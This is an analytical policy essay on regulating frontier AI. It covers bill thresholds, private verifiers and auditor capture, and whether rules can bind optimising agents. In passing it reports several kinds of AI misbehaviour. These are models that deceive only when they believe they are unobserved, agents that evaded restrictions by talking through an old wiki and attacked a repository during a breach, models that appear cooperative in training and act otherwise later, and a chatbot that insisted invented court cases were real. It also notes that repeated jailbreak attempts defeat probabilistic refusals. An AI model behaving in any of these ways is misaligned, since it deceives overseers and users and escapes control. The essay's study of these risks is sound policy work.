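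The July version of FRONTIER also shows how hard it is to write reporting rules for systems that recognise tests. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a model deceiving its developer, outside a designed evaluation, to subvert controls. Excluding tests makes sense because companies run them to provoke bad behaviour. But a model that deceives people only when it believes the situation is real would produce such incidents where people are least likely to be watching for them.

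Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The requirement for imminent risk is a problem if models can recognise tests, because a regulator who suspected that a model was hiding its intentions might be unable to show that harm was imminent until the model acted.

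### What should trigger the rules

Governments that want to license or ban the most capable systems have to define which systems qualify. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have applied to developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk.

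Compute is an attractive regulatory threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. Few companies have enough chips for this, so a regulator can identify which ones to contact.

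But training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering the same capability, and it would cover more developers as it fell.

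Cohen also calls compute a crude measure, but would use it to clear systems that are certainly too weak to escape. The remaining systems would face the ban unless they purely imitated people. Cohen acknowledges that this would stop some harmless and useful agents. The ban would also require other countries to cooperate, through treaties with verification or through restrictions on the hardware they can buy. A badly placed threshold is a much bigger problem for a ban than for a licence, since a licensing authority can examine a harmless system and approve it.

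OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One obvious difficulty is that reinforcement learning doesn't affect it, so two models with the same pretraining loss could differ greatly in how well they pursue long-term goals, the ability that worries Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development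 inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures measure the danger more directly but depend much more on the company's own definitions.

An agent can become more capable by using more computing power while it runs, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure. Takayuki Osogami (2025) therefore proposes, in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, to regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they take without human involvement.

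Suppose a rule required a licence for any agent that took more than 100 actions in a row without a person's approval. It would cover an agent that ran a company's accounts for a week but not one that booked a flight. A regulator could check compliance from logs, and the rule would apply to models of any size. But firms would find ways around it. An agent could write a program containing 1,000 commands and run it as a single action, or 20 agents could take 50 actions each and pass the work along. An employee could also restart the count by clicking "approve" every few minutes without reading.

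Autonomy also describes what people allow an agent to do, while the argument for a ban concerns what the agent is able to do. An agent limited to 100 actions might find a way to remove the limit. Osogami's measure is better for deciding which uses need a licence, and compute or capability tests are better for deciding which models need close examination before anyone uses them. A sensible law could use both and let officials change the thresholds without new legislation.

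### Private regulators and who pays them

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave testing to private organisations. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

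A private regulator can attract more expertise by paying technical staff more than a government can, and it can change its methods without waiting for new rules. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act shows how this might work. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk, while verifiers would monitor companies continuously and report at least twice a year.

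Hadfield also co-wrote the case for a ban, and the two proposals are compatible. Private regulators could oversee systems that people can test, and the ban would cover the rest.

The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

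The market for AI verifiers would be especially small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared them equally, losing one customer would cost a verifier 60% of its business. The institute suggests that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that approval requirements would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

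Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This prevents a direct bribe, but a developer that disliked the results could still hire someone else the following year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI legislation could copy all three changes, although rechecking is harder when few people know how to do the original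 test.

Secrecy can weaken even a strict evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, but outsiders still cannot check its reasoning, as a government regulator with legal access to the same evidence could.

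Government evaluators can also depend too much on the companies they evaluate. The American aviation regulator relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. The regulator did not fully understand a flight-control program that could act on a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside the companies and would probably depend on company staff to explain new models, so they would need enough knowledge of their own to disagree with those staff.

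A regulatory market is also harder to run for the worst risks, because the government cannot compare private regulators by their results. Driverless cars crash often enough to show which of their regulators are doing well, but a careless verifier of long-term planning agents would have the same record as a careful one until the first time an agent took over. Competition would then favour whichever verifier charged less. To tell them apart, the government would have to assess the quality of their tests, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to buy.

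## Can an optimisation process be regulated? The general arguments

Some critics think that no rule can govern an optimiser, because it treats breaking a rule as just one more drawback to weigh. Others think an optimiser could obey rules in principle but will find loopholes faster than officials can close them. More hopeful writers reply that institutions have time to adjust, or that officials can keep revising their rules as results come in.

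### Boundaries without a price

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a listed thing, and a programmer can build it into a filter. A norm, such as "do not assert something without enough evidence", also applies in situations that nobody has listed. Sarma argues that to follow norms, a system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit elsewhere can justify crossing them, and must have an alarm that halts it when it is about to cross one.

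Sarma concludes that the alarm must interrupt the process directly rather than rely on more reasoning, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove without thinking. If a system's judgement is failing, a check that relies on the same judgement may fail too, and a separate check would need a further check of its own.

Sarma mainly criticises language models that developers train on human ratings. People compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences as a single number, and training adjusts the language model to score higher. Accuracy, politeness and safety all go into that number. Sarma argues that if accuracy adds 100 points, the system will sacrifice it to gain 101 points of user satisfaction. Giving accuracy more weight only raises the number of points needed to outweigh it. The system also cannot halt, because it always moves on to the next-best output.

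On this view, flattery and invented facts are permanent features of such models. Sarma cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which ChatGPT gave lawyers court decisions that did not exist and, when the lawyers asked, replied that the decisions were real.

### From training score to behaviour

The argument assumes that a model trained on a single score maximises that score in use. Sarma assumes that maximising an objective fully determines everything such a model does. But the reward model normally plays no part once a customer is using the language model. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software picks one of the likely ones. That calculation need not involve comparing points of accuracy with points of satisfaction. As Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap shows, an optimisation process can produce something that does not itself optimise. Training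 may have produced a network that trades accuracy against satisfaction, or one with a fixed habit of refusing certain requests.

A system that always picks the highest-scoring word can still follow a fixed rule. For example, a simple program could give "refuse" a score of 1 whenever a request mentions nerve gas, and give every other answer 0. It would refuse every such request, whatever the benefit of answering.

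Sarma's treatment of human beings makes the step harder to defend. Sarma accepts that evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproductive success alone, produced people who can refuse to trade away a principle. Sarma's explanation is that evolution built mental mechanisms that follow their own logic and do not track reproductive success from moment to moment. Training by reward might do the same to a neural network. Sarma replies that a trained disposition is by definition a weighted part of the reward function, but this confuses the disposition with the score that shaped it.

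A weaker version of the argument holds. Trained refusals do fail, and a language model usually leaves some probability on every possible answer. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, someone who can try 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer. Successful "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, are good evidence that present boundaries are not absolute, but they do not show that training could never produce firmer ones. People also give way under pressure, and Sarma still counts them as able to follow norms.

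In any case, a regulator could not use the two conditions as a test. Sarma says outside observation can show that a system lacks the alarm but never that it has one, so no system could pass.

### Stopping the system from outside

Designers can also impose a limit that is enforced outside the system. A penalty lowers an option's score, whereas a hard constraint removes the option. If a trading firm caps orders at €1 million, a €2 million order will not reach the market, however much profit the program predicts. Sarma objects that designers who rank objectives in strict order must still decide how much of the top one is enough, which reveals how they trade it off against the others. That objection does not apply to a cap, which holds regardless of what a larger order would earn.

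Sarma accepts that external limits can block particular outputs but calls this "external management, not internal governance". The distinction may matter for a theory of agency, but it matters less for law, which can require external limits on a system that has no internal governance, just as it can require a speed limiter on a lorry.

Sarma's practical advice supports regulation. He tells companies to treat the system as an instrument, check every consequential output, and accept that people bear all of the responsibility. Britain's data-protection regulator takes a similar view of autonomy. This principle rules out blaming the agent, but it does not settle how a developer, a software company and a user should divide the haulier's $300,000 loss.

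Even if the impossibility proof fails, Sarma is right that a finite list of limits will miss cases nobody foresaw, as the water agent's low pressure shows. Sarma also describes how human review can decay. Suppose a company gives a claims reviewer an AI system and raises the daily load from 20 cases to 200. In an eight-hour day, the time for each case falls from 24 minutes to 2.4. The reviewer starts to check whether the output looks right instead of whether it is right, and ends up optimising for a shorter queue. A law that requires human review therefore needs to protect the time for it, which few of the rules in the earlier cases do.

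### Finding gaps faster than officials close them

A system that could follow norms might still defeat them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for training AI as though the world would not react to it. The standard mathematics assumes that the chance of reaching a new state s′ depends only on the present state s and the action a, written P(s′|s,a). Once a company deploys a system that follows policy π, people and other programs adapt to it. The probabilities then depend on the policy too, written P_π(s′|s,a), and the system faces conditions that were missing from its training.

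In their example, rival booking agents learn to make phantom reservations so that their users always get a table. Restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every program has done its job.

Regulators also adapt, but more slowly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that external rules work differently once a system can model them and search for gaps faster than officials can respond. Each new rule loses some of its effect as the system optimises against it. JPMorgan's electricity traders exploited gaps in rules in much the same way, without AI.

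Suppose a program finds one new gap in the rules each week and officials need 20 weeks to close each one. About 20 gaps will be open at any time. Even if the officials worked twice as fast, about 10 would be open. Officials could instead search each rule for gaps before publishing it. Suppose a draft has 20 gaps, and the officials' software and a firm's software each have a 90% chance of finding each one. The officials will close 18 on average, but the firm will still have an 85% chance of finding at least one that they missed. This assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same gaps, and the officials would do better.

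However, officials do not always need a new rule before they can act. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways the day after one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break. When officials have such a power, the main constraint is how quickly they detect the problem. Exploiting a gap often leaves traces, such as odd payments or cars in closed lanes. A capable system might look for gaps that leave none, but a system can also find one without looking for it, as the simulated traders that learned to hold back did.

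General prohibitions weaken the argument further, because a court can apply a ban on manipulation or unfair practices to a new trick that no rule specifically mentions. Suppose a gap earns a firm $1 million a week for 10 weeks. If the authorities later take back the $10 million and add a fine of the same size, exploiting the gap loses money on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds 50%. Slow enforcement can therefore still deter, provided that whoever exploits the gap considers the expected penalty. A program that maximises daily profit will ignore that penalty unless the firm builds it into the reward, as Garra did in simulated markets. The law must also forbid the harm, and two pricing programs that independently learn to avoid a price war may break no law.

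A general prohibition also lets investigators look at managers' decisions, which are far fewer than an agent's actions and usually made more slowly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and many states' attorneys general. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may overlook how OpenAI designed the test and what its managers decided, which would give the company a ready-made defence.

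Trivedi and colleagues still see a role for institutions. They want companies to answer for the design of AI systems as well as their use, just as carmakers had to add seat belts and drug companies had to run clinical trials. They also want developers to test AI among people and programs that adapt to it. Their argument is strong against detailed rules that take months to amend, but weaker against a hard limit at a point every action must pass through or a broad ban with a serious chance of detecting violations.

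### How much time institutions have

The argument about speed is most worrying if capable optimisers spread quickly into every activity that rules cover. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without escaping human control.

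Their argument is based on the delay between inventing a method and relying on it. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to detect the condition early.

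Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of an AI agent without approving its every action, by restricting its permissions, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone gave it more power. For the remaining risks, they would rather prepare to limit the damage from shocks, which they call resilience, than restrict who may build powerful AI. In their view, such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They cite the trading halts introduced after the 2010 flash crash as a successful adaptation.

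The paperclip example assumes that a badly designed agent fails early and visibly, but a model that recognises when it is being tested may not. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help people detect it as well as make it possible. They concede that regulators could act too late if adoption is very rapid, and that both markets and regulators handled social media poorly.

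Adoption has since grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and that 88% of organisations now use AI. These figures don't measure how much people rely on AI, so they don't refute the claim about high-stakes work. But they make it risky to assume that regulators of ordinary office software have decades to prepare.

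The Hugging Face breach is a more direct challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository. No customer had to adopt anything for these incidents to happen. The 2025 essay located risk mainly in deployment, but slow adoption offers no protection against accidents inside a developer's own tests. Resilience still helps, because stronger defences at the target work against both human and AI intruders.

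Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their position in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect organisations to set the pace of change, but they write that institutions "need serious reforms" and that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had emphasised avoiding drastic intervention. The two positions are compatible, but the later one implies that institutions must use whatever time they have to rebuild.

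Critics also question whether AI's dangers will emerge slowly just because its economic effects do. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual impacts do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but fears that it could quickly become dangerous in many fields. The critic is right to distinguish the two, because a few attackers can misuse a new hacking ability within days, even if most companies take years to reorganise around AI. The Knight essay answers that resilience can reduce such risks without extraordinary government powers, but it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Resilience measures that have not been funded do not justify forgoing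 restrictions.

The disagreement over restriction is narrower than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences for building AI models but object much less to permits for particular uses. They attribute the light regulation of driverless cars partly to the constant threat that a company could lose its licence.

### Revising rules as results come in

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, doubt that anyone can forecast AI's effects well enough to write the right rules in advance. They describe AI as part of a complex system whose many parts interact, so that a small fault can cascade. They recommend that regulators intervene early and on a large scale, revise rules as they learn more, and act on weaker evidence when harm could spread. (Kolt also co-wrote the case for banning long-term planning agents, but this Cohen is the mathematician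 Reuven Cohen.)

Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in a popular AI agent. If the fault is real, it has already cost 10 firms $100,000 each, and the number of affected firms will double every week. Suspending the agent would cost its users $5 million. If the fault is real, suspending the agent now limits the damage to $1 million, while waiting six weeks for a full study lets the damage reach $64 million, and the regulator then has to suspend the agent anyway. Acting now is cheaper on average if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 7%. If the fault could not spread beyond the first 10 firms, waiting for the study would be better. The case for acting on weak evidence therefore depends on how connected the system is, which a regulator can often find out before it understands the fault.

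Kolt and colleagues also prefer broad standards to rules that try to anticipate every contingency. They note that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks allow revisions without specifying what information should prompt them. They see advantages in that flexibility, but it also lets officials collect reports and do nothing. Singh (2026) raises this problem about outside evaluators in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access comparable to employees', but access achieves little unless companies have to act on what the evaluators find. A rule could, for instance, require a developer to suspend a test when an agent leaves its permitted network.

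Firms will respond to each revision of a rule. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes companies that split systems into modules to stay below a regulatory threshold, or move functions to another country. Paz proposes that regulators simulate such responses before adopting a rule. The evidence comes from research on why engineering students drop out, in which students arrange their courses to satisfy the university's requirements. This makes it plausible that people adapt to rules in general, but it is weak evidence that simulations would predict AI companies' behaviour, because a university can follow the same students for years, while AI companies control most of the data about their own systems.

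Governing by feedback also needs a good measure of harm. No one could tell from TikTok's count of removed videos whether its feed had stopped repeating the permitted ones. A firm that knows how this year's results will shape next year's rule has a reason to manage those results, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Feedback also works only if society survives the first failure, and Michael Cohen and colleagues doubt that it would survive one caused by a long-term planning agent. Kolt and colleagues allow for this by supporting a calibrated precautionary principle, which can require a developer to prove safety first when a risk could spread quickly and do grave damage.

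### Training agents to obey the law

The instruments discussed so far mostly act on an AI system from outside. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build obedience to the law into the agent. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into code, but language models can read laws as written. An agent could therefore in principle consider a broad range of laws, including those that depend on words like "reasonable".

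O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal focuses on high-stakes uses, especially in government. An official who wants to break the law usually needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse. An agent that carried out every order would remove that check. The proposal would therefore require agents to serve their users only within the law, and would place legal duties on the agents directly. Agents could have these duties without having the rights of a person.

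If it worked, the proposal would answer part of the argument about speed, because an agent trained to respect a law's purpose would not look for ways around it, though one that respected only the wording might look just as hard. Obeying the law would also not prevent legal harms, such as high prices that two programs reach without an agreement.

Regulating an AI system through trained principles depends on whether those principles carry over to situations outside the training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly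 on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

These results count against Sarma's prediction that training can only suppress the particular violations it targets. They also suggest that if a regulator published a fixed test of legal compliance, developers could train on similar questions and produce models that passed without becoming more law-abiding elsewhere. An examiner would need to keep some tests secret and change their form, as the European Commission does with its tests of TikTok's feed.

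Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more cautious. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view deserves weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. It is compatible with the earlier finding because it draws on a wider experience of training, rather than the best results of particular methods. Neither finding measures obedience to law, and a model that gives good advice on a moral dilemma could still misread a tax statute.

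Trivedi and colleagues add that a capable model may learn to appear cooperative in training and act differently afterwards. But even a sincere and very reliable agent would need outside limits. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and broke the law in one of every 10,000, there would be 100 violations a day, and somebody would have to detect and stop them and compensate the victims.
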